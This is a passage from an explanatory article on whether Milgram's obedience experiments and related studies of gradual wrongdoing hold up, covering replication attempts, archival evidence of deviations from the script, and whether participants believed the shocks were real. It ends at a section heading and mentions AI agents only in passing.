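# Do the Classic Experiments on Gradual Wrongdoing Hold Up, and What Can They Say About AI Agents?

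## What are the classic findings, and what would count as replicating them?

Incremental wrongdoing is serious misconduct that a person reaches through a series of acts, each only slightly worse than the last. Accounts of fraud, atrocity and organisational disaster often follow this pattern, and psychologists have run experiments on it, or on things close to it, since the 1960s. A few of those experiments are cited nearly every time someone wants evidence that ordinary people slide into serious harm by small steps. They are now also cited in discussions of AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) to support the prediction that an agent that breaks a minor rule will eventually break a major one.

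The best-known findings come from the obedience experiments that psychologist Stanley Milgram ran at Yale University in 1961 and 1962. An experimenter ordered members of the public to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks. The shocks were fake, and Milgram took care to hide that. *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) reported that, in the version that made the work famous, 26 of 40 men went on to the strongest shock, marked 450 volts.

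A separate line of work concerns escalation of commitment, which means putting more resources into a failing course of action, especially one that the person chose. Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, had 240 business students role-play an investment decision and argued that bad results can lead people to commit more money when they might be expected to pull out. Participants in such studies do nothing wrong, but the work is relevant here because each new investment grows out of the last one, which is also how people describe a slide into misconduct.

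The most recent of the three is laboratory work on dishonesty. In *The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty*, Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues (2016) gave people repeated chances to lie for their own benefit and found that the lies grew with repetition. In *Why being dishonest is a slippery slope*, Garrett (2016) illustrates the slippery-slope effect with a lawyer tempted for the first time to add a few extra hours to a client's bill. The claim is that giving in makes larger dishonest acts more likely later.

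### Milgram's baseline procedure

Milgram recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 from New Haven and the surrounding towns, through a newspaper advertisement and direct mail, for what he described as a study of memory and learning. They included postal clerks, high school teachers, salesmen, engineers and labourers. Each received $4.50, and the experimenter told them the money was theirs no matter what happened after they arrived.

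Each session had three people. A 31-year-old biology teacher in a gray technician's coat played the experimenter. A mild-mannered 47-year-old accountant, trained by Milgram, posed as a second volunteer. The only real participant drew a slip from a hat to assign him the role of "teacher" or "learner", but both slips had "Teacher" written on them, so he was always the teacher. He then saw the accountant strapped into an "electric chair" in the next room with an electrode on his wrist. The experimenter said that the shocks could be extremely painful but caused no permanent tissue damage.

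The teacher sat at a panel of 30 switches that ran from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. Labels over groups of switches went from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only "XXX". The teacher received one real shock of 45 volts as a sample. He read out word pairs, tested the learner's memory of them, and gave a shock for every wrong answer, moving one switch higher each time and announcing the voltage first. The learner followed a fixed schedule of about three wrong answers to each correct one. The teacher first did a practice run of seven shocks, up to 105 volts, and then started again from 15.

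The learner did not complain until 300 volts, when he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. The experimenter told the teacher to wait five to ten seconds, count silence as a wrong answer and carry on. The learner pounded again after 315 volts and made no sound after that.

When a participant hesitated, the experimenter used up to four scripted phrases, or prods, always in the same order. He began with "Please continue" or "Please go on", moved to "The experiment requires that you continue", then to "It is absolutely essential that you continue", and ended with "You have no other choice, you must go on." A participant who still refused after the last of these was free to stop. If he gave way and balked again later, the sequence began afresh. (That is the script on paper. Archival researchers have since found that the sessions did not always follow it.)

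None of Milgram's 40 participants stopped before 300 volts. Five men stopped there, four after 315, two after 330, and one each after 345, 360 and 375. The remaining 26, or 65%, went to the end. Participants typically sweated, trembled and stuttered, and 14 of the 40 had fits of nervous laughter. Milgram had described the set-up beforehand to 14 Yale psychology students and asked how many people out of 100 would finish. Their guesses ranged from 0 to 3, with a mean of 1.2.

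Milgram added the screams familiar from films and textbooks after the first version, in which the learner only pounded on the wall. In the next version, participants heard tape-recorded protests through the wall: grunts from 75 volts, a shout at 120 that the shocks were becoming painful, a demand at 150 to be let out, an agonised scream by 270, and silence after 330. Many modern versions stop at the demand to be let out, known as the 150-volt point. With these protests, 25 of 40 participants went to the end. A later version, in which the learner also mentioned a heart condition, produced 26 of 40, the same result as the first version, and accounts of the two get mixed up. Uzelac and Yang, in *Obedience to Authority*, an open teaching text, merge the two scripts by having the learner bang on the wall and demand release at 150 volts. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, use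 "baseline" for the first version with a voice. The archival history *Milgram's Obedience to Authority experiments* (2011) traces the famous 65% to the first official run, the one with only the pounding, and the term "baseline condition" is best kept for that run.

### Three claims behind one percentage

People cite the 65% in support of at least three different claims. The prevalence claim is that many people put in this situation end up doing the harmful act. Another claim is that small steps lead them to it, so fewer would do it if they faced the full act at once. Claims about mechanism try to explain what happens in the person's mind. Milgram proposed the agentic state, in which a person sees himself as carrying out someone else's wishes and feels no responsibility for the result. The main rival explanation is engaged followership, in which people continue because they identify with the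 experimenter's scientific goal.

The baseline condition is direct evidence for the prevalence claim, which is about how many people obey and so needs no comparison group. The students' guesses show that the result was unexpected. But the baseline covers only 40 men in one laboratory, and the obedience rate (the share of participants who continue to the last shock the design allows) varies greatly with the situation. Haslam and colleagues list rates from 1 in 40, when participants could choose the shock level themselves, to 37 in 40, when they only read out the words and someone else pressed the switch.

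The experiment can't show whether small steps made the men more likely to comply, because all 40 started at the lowest shock and were told to increase it by the same small steps. The 26 who pressed the last switch might have done so if asked at the start. Testing the claim requires a gradual-versus-abrupt comparison, in which one group reaches the act by small steps and another is asked to do it at once. Suppose the experimenter had told a second group of 40 to give 450 volts for the first wrong answer. If about 26 had complied, the steps would have added nothing, but if only 4 had, the steps would look very important.

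None of the 23 conditions that Haslam and colleagues list isolates the effect of the gradual steps. In one condition participants chose the shock level themselves, but this removed the order to increase the shocks, so it tests the effect of orders rather than steps. Milgram later suggested that the step-by-step character of the task helped keep participants obeying, because each shock has to be justified and stopping means admitting that the earlier ones were wrong. That is plausible, but he was interpreting the behavior of people who had all received the same treatment.

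The break-off points don't show whether the small steps kept the men going. No one refused during the first twenty switches, which went up to 300 volts, but the learner also gave no sign of distress during them. Five men quit as soon as he pounded on the wall, and the other nine who quit did so within the next five switches. The gradual increase may have lulled the men, or they may have had little to object to until the pounding.

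The missing comparison, between participants who escalate gradually and participants told to give 450 volts at once, is hard to run properly. By the time a participant in the baseline condition pressed the last switch, he had heard the victim pound twice and had then given eight shocks to a man who made no sound. A newcomer who has to give 450 volts for the first wrong answer knows none of this, so if he behaves differently, the cause could be either the missing steps or the missing information about the victim. A careful design would have to give both groups the same information, for instance by having the newcomer take over from another teacher just before the end.

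The percentage also doesn't distinguish between the proposed mechanisms, since someone in the agentic state and someone devoted to the progress of science would both go to 450 volts. Neither explanation requires the gradual steps. A man who really saw himself as a mere instrument ought to press the last switch first if told to. Evidence for one of the three claims therefore doesn't carry over to the others, and a study can repeat Milgram's result without providing evidence for or against the other two.

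### What counts as a replication

A direct replication follows the original procedure as closely as possible. Milgram came close to running one himself when he repeated the heart-condition version with the same script but different actors as experimenter and learner. The number of participants who went to 450 volts fell from 26 of 40 (65%) to 20 of 40 (50%). Chance alone can produce a difference that large in samples of 40. By the usual calculation, 26 of 40 is compatible with a true rate between about 50% and 78%, so a repeat that came out at 55% would not be a failure. A direct replication also has the same gaps as the original. Milgram's baseline condition had no comparison group told to give 450 volts at the start, so repeating it exactly would not show whether the gradual increase mattered.

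A partial replication repeats only part of the original experiment, usually for ethical reasons. Uzelac and Yang describe the best-known case, by Jerry Burger in 2009. Burger repeated Milgram's heart-condition version but stopped at 150 volts, because most of Milgram's participants who passed that point had gone on to the end. He screened out vulnerable volunteers, told the rest several times that they could leave and keep the money, and cut the sample shock to 15 volts. He found that 70% were willing to go past 150 volts, against 82.5% in Milgram's comparable condition, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 70% isn't comparable to Milgram's 65%, which is the share who went all the way to 450 volts. Estimating how many of Burger's participants would have reached 450 volts requires assuming that people today who pass 150 volts would continue as Milgram's did.

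A conceptual replication tests the same idea with a different procedure. Mel Slater and colleagues did this in 2006 with a computer-generated learner in virtual reality. According to Uzelac and Yang, Slater's team found, as Milgram had, that people complied more when the learner was hidden than when they could see and hear her. Agreement between the studies suggests that the finding does not depend on one laboratory's setup. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because either the idea or the new procedure could be at fault.

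Effect sizes make studies easier to compare because they measure how large a difference is, not just whether there is one. In Milgram's experiments, 25 of 40 participants (62.5%) finished when the learner's voice came through the wall, and 16 of 40 (40%) finished when the learner was in the same room. The effect size can be given as the difference, 22.5 percentage points, or as an odds ratio. The odds of finishing were 25 to 15 in the first condition and 16 to 24 in the second, and dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.5. With only 40 people in each condition, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to about 44 percentage points.

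A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of many studies, normally giving more weight to the more precise ones, to get a steadier estimate than any single study provides. Haslam and colleagues did something similar with Milgram's own data. Across 21 conditions and 740 participants, 43.6% went to the maximum shock. That average depends on which situations Milgram happened to try, so it is not a natural rate of human obedience. More usefully, they coded each condition on 14 properties, such as how near the learner was, and found that eight were associated with higher or lower obedience. The size of the steps was not among the 14, and pooling cannot show its effect because none of the pooled studies compared different step sizes.

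Pooling studies is also vulnerable to publication bias, which occurs when positive results are published more often than null ones. Suppose 20 laboratories test an effect that does not exist, each accepting the usual 5% risk of a false positive. On average, one of them will find the effect. If that laboratory publishes and the other 19 do not, the literature will contain only one study, with a positive result. Something similar can happen within one research programme, for various reasons. Haslam and colleagues note that Milgram's book covered only 18 of his 23 conditions, and that the ten textbooks they surveyed mentioned an average of 7.6. Few people have heard of the condition in which the learner was the teacher's friend or relative, where 3 of 20 participants continued to the end.

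Preregistration is a partial remedy. Researchers publish their hypotheses and analysis plan before they collect the data, which makes it harder to drop an awkward result or present a lucky one as the expected one, but doesn't fix a design that lacks the right comparison. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) preregistered a replication of Staw's experiment, among others, and found partial support for his finding.

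Partial support is a fairly typical outcome of replication, and a simple verdict of success or failure hides it. FORRT, an open-research organisation, maintains a searchable atlas of more than 4,400 findings paired with replication attempts, each labelled with an outcome such as successful, mixed or failed. Its introductory page, *Has this study been replicated?*, warns that coverage is incomplete and that nobody should take a record as a verdict on a single paper. The labels are also an awkward fit for research on incremental wrongdoing, because each applies to a whole study and the dispute is usually about one of the claims people have attached to it.

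Nobody can replicate a historical case study in this sense, because the events happened once and there is no second group to compare. One example is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's account of how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

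## How far did Milgram's reports match what happened in his laboratory?

Milgram's sessions were also one-off events, and for decades readers had only his own account of them: an article in 1963, a longer one in 1965 and the book *Obedience to Authority* in 1974. He died in 1984. His papers are at Yale, where researchers have been able to read his notebooks and data sheets and listen to tapes of the sessions since about the mid-1990s. Gina Perry, an Australian writer, wrote the harshest account, a 2012 book based on four years of work on the archive. Brannigan (2013), in *Stanley Milgram’s Obedience Experiments*, reviews the book favourably but points out that she had only 140 recordings from a programme of 780 participants. She could show that certain things happened in the laboratory, but not how often.

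Only some of the discrepancies can affect the obedience rate. An experimenter can raise the rate by pushing harder than the script allows, but a misleading debriefing can't change it because the debriefing comes after the last shock.

### The range behind the 65%

Milgram ran his 23 conditions between August 1961 and May 1962, most with 40 participants and some with 20. The share who went to 450 volts ranged from nobody to 92.5%. Haslam and colleagues checked the counts against his handwritten data sheets, and these are some of them:

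| What was distinctive about the condition | Reached 450 volts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Participant read the words while someone else pressed the switch | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |
| Two actors posing as fellow teachers urged the participant on | 29 of 40 | 72.5% |
| Learner only pounded on the wall (baseline condition) | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| All participants were women | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| Dingy office in Bridgeport instead of Yale | 19 of 40 | 47.5% |
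| Participant held the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| Experimenter left after giving the instructions | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
| Learner was a friend or relative | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| Two actors posing as fellow teachers refused to go on | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Participant chose the shock level | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |

The zeros come from conditions in which an experimenter wanted the shocks to stop. In one, he told the participant to stop while the learner insisted on continuing, and none of the 20 participants went to 450 volts. Haslam and colleagues left out two conditions of this kind because going to 450 volts there meant disobeying, so their range starts at 2.5%. A condition with two experimenters who gave opposite orders counts as 0% or 20%, depending on which of its two parts one uses.

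To find out what drove the differences, Haslam and colleagues put the other 21 conditions into a statistical model that estimates the influence of each feature while holding the others constant. Participants were less likely to finish if nobody explicitly ordered them to raise the shocks, if fellow teachers rebelled, if they were physically closer to the learner or knew him personally, if the experimenter was out of the room, or if two experimenters disagreed. They were more likely to finish if someone else pressed the switch. Oddly, obedience was also higher when the person in charge was apparently another volunteer and not a scientist. Haslam and colleagues suspect that this result comes from overlap between the predictors. The prestige of Yale, the participant's sex and the learner's heart condition made no reliable difference.

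The explicit order had the strongest effect. With it, 49% of participants reached 450 volts, and without it 12% did. In one of the conditions without an order, the participant sat with two actors who proposed a higher shock every time. The lowest of the three proposals set the level, so the participant could hold it down, and only 7 of 40 reached 450 volts. Since the scale was finely graded, this is some evidence against the idea that small steps lead people to give higher and higher shocks without anyone giving orders.

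The model supports only cautious conclusions, though. Several of its features occur in only one condition, so the estimated effect of knowing the learner, for example, is a comparison between 20 people and everyone else. The model also assumes that the experimenter behaved the same way from August to May.

### Off the script

Milgram wrote in 1963 that the experimenter's responses had to be standardised. Besides the four prods, he listed two replies to particular objections: that the shocks caused no permanent tissue damage, and that the teacher had to go on whether the learner liked it or not. His accounts don't quite agree, since the 1965 article mentions only the last prod. The psychologist John Darley noticed in 1995 that even the transcripts in Milgram's book departed from the list, and concluded that the experimenter was saying whatever would keep the participant going.

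Gibson (2013), in *‘The last possible resort’*, found on the tapes a tactic that Milgram never reported in print. On 22 August 1961, in the first condition where participants heard the learner's voice, a participant balked after giving 120 volts and said he would continue only if the learner agreed. John Williams, who played the experimenter, apparently left the room for just under a minute, then came back and falsely reported that the learner seemed willing. The participant carried on. Later that evening, Milgram and Williams agreed to keep the tactic as a last resort for people who had resisted the ordinary prods and had explicitly asked for someone to check on the learner. Williams used it twice more in that condition and broke these rules both times, leaving before he had tried the fourth prod and without a clear request to check on the learner. One of these participants had balked at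 180 volts and then gave seven more shocks before he balked again. Milgram seems to have dropped the tactic after that.

Three of the 40 participants met this tactic, so its effect on the numbers is limited. If all three went to 450 volts and would otherwise have quit, the rate for that condition would have been 55% without the tactic, instead of 62.5%. But the tactic complicates the claim about small steps. Someone who resumes after being falsely told that the victim is willing may be acting on that new information, and not on momentum from the earlier shocks.

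The problem seems to have grown as the programme went on. *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies* (Russell, 2024) reports that Perry heard Williams end the early sessions promptly once a participant had refused the fourth prod, but that by the women's condition, near the end of the series, he was pressing on well past that point. He urged one woman to continue 26 times. Another sat idle for half an hour, during which he brought her coffee, before she gave in. Three women later told a psychiatrist, whom Milgram had asked to interview former participants, that Williams had railroaded them. The published rules restarted the sequence of prods each time a participant resumed, so they would have allowed 26 urgings if the woman kept giving in. But by Milgram's stated criterion, anyone who refused the fourth prod had already disobeyed, so continuing after that did break the rules.

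Milgram claimed that women obeyed as often as men, both at 65%, but if Williams pushed the women harder, the two figures don't measure the same thing. Changes in pressure over time also weaken any comparison between an early condition and a late one when the gap is small. Brannigan suggests that varying pressure could explain why three very different conditions each had a 65% rate. That's possible, but he has no count of extra prods for each condition, and with 40 people in each, similar rates can easily recur by chance.

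### What Milgram left out

Milgram adjusted his baseline procedure a good deal before settling on it. In late 1960 his students ran a rough pilot in which 60% of participants went to the end. Jarrett (2010), in *Milgram’s personal archive reveals how he created the ‘strongest obedience situation’*, uses Milgram's own description of his aim in the title. Russell explains that Milgram wanted the first official experiment to produce a high rate because a low one would have surprised nobody. Milgram built a more convincing shock machine and chose his actors carefully. Russell (2014), in *Stanley Milgram’s Obedience to Authority “Relationship” Condition*, adds that he changed the label on the last switch from "LETHAL" to "XXX".

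In the students' pilot, participants could see the learner through a translucent screen, and Milgram noticed that some of them looked away while they gave the shocks, so he tried a solid wall. In July 1961, with the learner out of sight and making no sound, nearly everyone went to 450 volts. Milgram wanted a lower rate, because if everyone obeyed he could not tell more obedient people from less obedient ones. He added the pounding on the wall, and in the first official run, in August, 65% went to 450 volts.

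The 65% figure is an honest count of what a new group of people did under the final procedure, where 26 of 40 obeyed to the end. Milgram also openly described the near-total obedience of the July pilot in his 1965 article. But he had searched for a procedure that would give a high figure, which undermines the use of 65% as a measure of how people ordinarily respond to authority. Edward Jones, who reviewed the original manuscript for a journal, called the experiment at best a "triumph of social engineering".

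*Milgram Revisited* (Smeulers 2020) reports that one of Milgram's design changes was to raise the number of switches from 12 to 30, which made each increase smaller. Smeulers thinks this was probably one of the main reasons for his results, and she may be right. Russell also counts the escalating scale among what Milgram called binding factors, features that keep a person in a situation he would rather leave. The archive shows that Milgram built small steps into the procedure on purpose, but he was changing much else at the same time, so it doesn't show how much they contributed.

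Milgram also left out the last condition he ran. In May 1962, 20 people each came to the laboratory with a friend or relative. A draw, which unlike the earlier ones was genuine, decided who would be the teacher. Once the learner was in the next room, Milgram told the learner that the shocks were fake and coached him to yell as the usual actor did. One father gave 165 volts, heard his son shout to be let out, and offered to return both their cheques if the experimenter would stop. The obedience rate was 15%, and Perry found a note in which Milgram called this result as powerful a demonstration of disobedience as could be found within the experiment.

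In his 1965 article, Milgram promised to describe an experiment on personal relationships elsewhere, but he left it out of his 1974 book. The psychologist Diana Baumrind had attacked his treatment of participants in 1964, and Russell suspects that Milgram withheld the experiment for fear of ethical critics. Perry offers the same explanation and another, that the result went against Milgram's argument about the power of authority. The timing favours the fear of critics, but Perry also found an unpublished fragment on the experiment that may have been a draft for the book, so Milgram may have wavered. Rochat and Blass (2014) published a report on it in *Milgram's Unpublished Obedience Variation and its Historical Relevance*, more than fifty years after the sessions.

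Leaving out this condition barely changes the average, since the pooled rate is 44.4% without it and 43.6% with it. But its result weakens the case that Milgram's conclusion applies generally. With only 20 people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 36%, but even the top of that range is far below 65%. A theory that people hand responsibility over to an authority has to explain why so few did so when they knew the person in the chair.

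Milgram's account of the debriefing was also misleading. The 1963 article uses the word "dehoax" in a heading, and describes a friendly reconciliation with the learner and an effort to reduce any tension. Perry established that participants in the first 18 conditions, around 600 people, went home without being told that the shocks were fake. Williams typically told them that the machine had been designed for small animals, so the learner had been in less pain than he seemed to be. Some waited months for the truth and others nearly a year. One man checked the death notices in the newspaper, afraid that he had killed the learner. Milgram withheld the truth so that word would not spread through New Haven and spoil the later sessions. In his book he wrote more carefully that every participant learned at least that the victim had not received *dangerous* shocks.

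Russell found other statements by Milgram that documents contradict. Milgram told Baumrind in 1964 that he had not expected participants to suffer such extreme tension, yet he had predicted "extreme tension" in a funding proposal of January 1961. Participants also signed a form releasing Yale from legal claims, and Milgram instructed the experimenter to present it while paying them and to mention that the project was not dangerous. This counts against his claim that he looked after his participants, and it gives readers reason to check his other claims. It doesn't change how many people pressed the last switch. By Milgram's own reasoning, an honest debriefing would have made the later numbers less trustworthy, because some participants would have arrived knowing that the shocks were fake.

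### How much survives

Milgram himself published most of the low obedience rates. His book includes the condition in which only one of 40 participants chose to go to 450 volts. He ran the variations to learn what raised and lowered obedience, and he found that it varied widely. Textbook authors later left out much of this variation. None of the ten textbooks that Haslam and colleagues surveyed mentioned the condition in which 37 of 40 participants continued to the end.

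This defence works better for large differences than for small ones. It would take an enormous change in Williams's manner to turn 1 in 40 into 26 in 40, so that difference surely reflects the situation. But a little extra persuasion on one side, or chance, could account for the gap between 47.5% in Bridgeport and 65% at Yale.

Smeulers, who studies the perpetrators of mass atrocities, concludes that the true obedience rates are somewhat lower than Milgram claimed but still high, and that probably about half of people would obey to the end. She relies partly on later replications and partly on the pooled rate of 43.6%, cited from Perry. The pooled rate can't support her estimate, because it averages Milgram's own counts, including those from sessions with extra prods, and nobody has corrected it for the faults found in the archive.

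Russell judges the experiments to be less ethical than people used to think but still methodologically valid. He accepts that the experimenter strayed from the script, but points out that other researchers who worked from Milgram's published description have typically found high obedience rates too. This is a good reply to the objection that Williams's badgering produced the high rates. It doesn't make the comparison between men and women reliable, or any other small difference between groups that faced different degrees of pressure. Russell also argues that the experiments could be valid even if participants didn't believe in the shocks, so long as they couldn't be sure that the shocks were fake.

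## Did Milgram's participants believe the shocks were real?

The obedience rate counts everyone who pressed the last switch, whatever they thought it did. Someone who thought the shock machine was fake had little reason to stop. If many of the 26 obedient men in the baseline condition thought so, the 65% rate overstates how many people would hurt a stranger on request. Researchers who test AI models face a similar problem when a model recognises the test. Russell's reply that uncertainty is enough doesn't establish how uncertain the participants were.

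Orne and Holland (1968), in *On the Ecological Validity of Laboratory Deceptions*, argued that people bring expectations into a laboratory. A participant would know, if only vaguely, that a university would not let a volunteer come to serious harm, and could conclude that going on would be "all right" despite the screams. The experimenter also sat calmly throughout, which supported that conclusion. As Russell recounts, Milgram replied in 1972 that 80.1% of participants said in a questionnaire that they had "fully" or "probably" believed the shocks were real.

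### What participants told Milgram afterwards

Milgram mailed the questionnaire to participants in the weeks and months after their sessions. One item offered five statements about what they had believed during the experiment, and his 1974 book gives the full breakdown. The table below shortens the statements slightly, and its last column is the number of obedient participants divided by the total in each row.

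| Statement chosen | Everyone | Defied | Went to 450 volts | Obedience rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I fully believed the learner was getting painful shocks | 369 (56.1%) | 230 | 139 | 37.7% |
| I had some doubts, but believed he was probably getting the shocks | 158 (24.0%) | 83 | 75 | 47.5% |
| I just wasn't sure | 40 (6.1%) | 22 | 18 | 45.0% |
| I had some doubts, and thought he was probably not getting the shocks | 75 (11.4%) | 28 | 47 | 62.7% |
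| I was certain he was not getting the shocks | 16 (2.4%) | 5 | 11 | 68.8% |
| Total | 658 | 368 | 290 | 44.1% |

Milgram's 80.1% is the sum of the top two rows. Taken at face value, these answers suggest the deception mostly worked, since only 91 of 658 people thought the shocks were probably or certainly fake. But people who doubted the shocks obeyed more. The obedience rate rises from 38% among full believers to 69% among the few who were certain the shocks were fake.

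Of all the respondents in the table, 44.1% went to 450 volts. Counting only those who fully believed the shocks were real lowers the rate to 37.7% (139 of 369), about 85% of the overall rate. Including those who probably believed brings it to 40.6% (214 of 527), or 92% of the overall rate.

These are averages over nearly all of Milgram's conditions, so 37.7% is not directly comparable to the famous 65% from the baseline condition. If doubt inflated baseline obedience by the same proportion, the 65% would fall to about 56%, or to about 59% if we scale the odds instead of the percentages. Both numbers are guesses, because the learner in the baseline condition only pounded on the wall, and participants there may have been easier or harder to convince than those who heard him shout.

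### The breakdown that stayed in the archive

Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata, compared the shock levels of people in each condition who fully believed the shocks were real with those of everyone else. Milgram never published this analysis, and Perry found it in the archive while researching her book. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2019) reanalysed the material in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram’s Obedience Experiments*, using 656 questionnaires (two fewer than in Milgram's table). In 18 of the 23 conditions, the full believers stopped at a lower shock on average.

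If belief made no difference, each condition would be equally likely to go either way, and 18 or more of the 23 would fit the pattern about once in 190 tries. The pattern is probably not luck, but the count doesn't show how big the gap was. The groups were also small. The 656 questionnaires average fewer than 29 per condition, and Murata split each condition's group in two, so it isn't surprising that five conditions didn't fit.

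The most widely repeated figure comes from an interview. Perry told Dolan (2019), in *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram’s experiments cast doubt on his claims*, that people who believed the learner was in pain were two and a half times more likely to defy the experimenter. Most readers will take that as a ratio of probabilities, which is inconsistent with Milgram's figures. Of the full believers, 62% defied, so a ratio of 2.5 would mean that only 25% of the others did, when in fact 48% did. Even among the 16 people who were certain that the shocks were fake, 31% defied.

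The claim that believers were "two and a half times more likely" to defy works as a ratio of odds. Among people who chose either of the first two statements (the believers), 313 defied and 214 obeyed, which gives odds of about 1.46. Among those who chose either of the last two (the sceptics), 33 defied and 58 obeyed, which gives odds of about 0.57. The ratio between the two is 2.6, about the size Perry and colleagues report, though they may have grouped the answers differently. In terms of probability, 59% of believers defied, compared with 36% of sceptics, so believers were roughly 1.6 times as likely to defy. That difference is substantial, but much smaller than the claim suggests.

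Perry also told Dolan that Milgram had suppressed the evidence and that the findings upend the traditional account. The first claim is half right. Milgram didn't publish the breakdown by condition, but his published table shows full belief in the shocks among 62.5% of those who defied and 47.9% of those who obeyed, so any reader could have seen the connection between belief and defiance. On the second claim, more than a third of the people who said they had fully believed in the shocks still went to the end. That is far fewer than the two thirds in the traditional account, but far more than the 1.2% that Milgram's students had predicted for the baseline.

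### One archive, two readings

Laura Niemi, Edouard Machery and John Doris also went through Milgram's data and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In Scientific American's *Milgram’s Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism* (2024), they write that participants overwhelmingly said they had believed the shocks were real, and that the obedient and the disobedient reported "very similar" levels of belief. They also point to the visible distress on the films, which would be hard to explain if participants had known the shocks were fake.

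Part of the disagreement is about what counts as belief. If it includes everyone who chose either of the first two statements, 85% of defiant participants and 74% of obedient participants believed the shocks were real, and those figures could just about be called similar. If only full belief counts, the figures are 62.5% and 47.9%, so fewer than half of the obedient participants believed. The gap grows only from 11 points to 15, but the two descriptions sound very different.

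The two teams also use the table to answer different questions. Niemi and colleagues find that most of the people who obeyed believed the shocks were real, at least on the looser definition, so disbelief can't be the general explanation of obedience. Perry and colleagues find that participants who believed were more likely to defy. Both findings are true, but Niemi and colleagues have the better answer to anyone who says that Milgram's participants simply saw through the hoax, while Perry and colleagues have shown that the raw obedience rates are probably somewhat too high as a measure of willingness to hurt.

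Pooling the conditions could have misled either side. Participants who had to hold the learner's hand on the shock plate were less likely to finish, and may also have found the shocks more convincing. Combining them with participants who heard only pounding could make belief appear linked to defiance even if it made no difference within any condition. Murata avoided this problem by comparing participants within each condition. The link between belief and defiance is therefore not just a product of mixing conditions, although its size in the pooled table may be.

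Participants filled in the questionnaire well after their sessions, when they already knew that no one had received a shock. (About 600 of them had gone home with a false explanation and learned the truth only later.) They had to recall whether they had believed something they now knew to be false. People are not very good at this, and it is hard to say which way the errors would run. Someone who wanted to help a Yale researcher might have been reluctant to report doubting the shocks, because that would mean having spoiled his experiment.

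*On Milgram Experiments* (2024), a blog post by a critic of Niemi and colleagues, gives another reason for caution. After a murder mystery game, players will say they believed a certain guest was the murderer, meaning that he was the murderer in the game. Similarly, a participant who reported believing in the shocks may have meant that they were part of the experiment as presented to him. Milgram's wording doesn't exclude this reading, but it is a strange way to describe the man who checked the newspaper's death notices for the learner. It also fits poorly with a question that offered "I was certain" and "I just wasn't sure" as alternatives, since people playing along with a story don't usually grade their confidence in it.

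### Straight after the last shock

Williams, the experimenter, interviewed participants as soon as they had finished, and Milgram secretly recorded many of the conversations. Hollander and Turowetz (2017), in *Normalizing trust*, studied 91 of these interviews, 46 with people who had gone to 450 volts and 45 with people who had refused at some point. Jarrett (2017), in *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the “obedience experiments” were not really dangerous*, summarises the reasons the obedient participants gave for continuing. The most common, which 72% gave at least once, was that the learner had not really been harmed. Just under 60% mentioned that they were following instructions, fewer than a quarter mentioned the importance of the experiment, and about one in ten mentioned having been paid.

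The 72% doesn't necessarily contradict Milgram's 80.1%, because believing that the learner was not really harmed is different from believing that he was not really shocked. One obedient participant said, "If it was that serious you woulda stopped me," trusting the experimenter to set a limit. Another explained the learner's silence by figuring that somebody had let him out. Neither claimed that the machine was fake. A participant who believed all the experimenter's assurances would think that the learner was in pain but would be fine. He could truthfully choose the top statement on Milgram's questionnaire and also belong to the 72%.

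Haslam and Reicher (2018), in *A truth that does not always speak its name*, read the interviews in much the same way, as evidence that participants trusted the experimenter not to let them do serious harm. They use this to defend engaged followership, which Hollander and Turowetz had argued against. Whoever is right about that, trust of this kind changes what the participants thought they were doing. Giving a man very painful shocks because a scientist has promised they are safe is bad, but it isn't the same as killing him on command, which is how people often retell the experiment.

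This trust also weakens the case that small steps led people to continue. A participant who thought the learner had gone silent because somebody had let him out believed he was giving the last shocks to an empty chair, so he didn't need to have been drawn in by the earlier shocks to give the later ones.

### Doubt as an excuse

All of this evidence comes from participants explaining their own behavior. A man who had just given 450 volts to someone who screamed had an obvious motive to tell the experimenter that he knew nobody was being hurt. A man who refused had the opposite motive, since walking out was admirable only if the shocks were real. These two motives would produce the pattern in the questionnaires even if everyone had believed equally at the time.

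The same pattern could also arise without self-deception, because obedient participants saw more of the staged events than defiant ones. Someone who quit at 150 volts had heard a few plausible complaints through a wall. Someone who went on heard the protests build up and then stop, while the experimenter looked on without concern. This odd scene could have made him suspicious even if he had not been at 150 volts, in which case his doubts would be a result of his obedience.

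In an article for students published by Hachette Learning, Hollander and Turowetz note that the experimenter was telling the participant to continue while the learner was demanding that he stop. They argue that obedient participants resolved the confusion by treating the situation as normal and acting as if the learner was not "really" being harmed. On this account, participants came to doubt the harm during the experiment, rather than guessing the truth at the start or inventing the doubt afterward, and the doubt made it easier to continue.

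The interviews are better evidence than the questionnaire of what participants were thinking, because they took place within minutes, before most participants knew the truth. Participants could still have invented excuses in that time, but what they did during the session is harder to dismiss as an excuse. The man who would go on past 120 volts only if the learner agreed was evidently not treating the shocks as fake at that point. He is only one case, though, and nobody has published a count of such moments across all the sessions.

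We can put rough limits on how much the excuses matter. If every expression of doubt was an excuse, then belief had no bearing on obedience and the pooled rate stays at 44%. If the questionnaire answers were all sincere, the rate among full believers is 38%. For a much lower estimate, suppose that the 72% from the interviews applies to all 290 obedient people in Milgram's table, that everyone in that 72% was a disbeliever, and that all 368 people who defied were believers. That leaves 81 obedient believers out of 449, or 18%. This must be too low, because it counts people who thought the learner was in pain but in no danger as if they had thought he was acting. Even at this rate, nearly one believer in five would have gone to 450 volts, averaged over situations many of which Milgram designed to make obedience harder.

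### Was doubt a good enough reason to go on?

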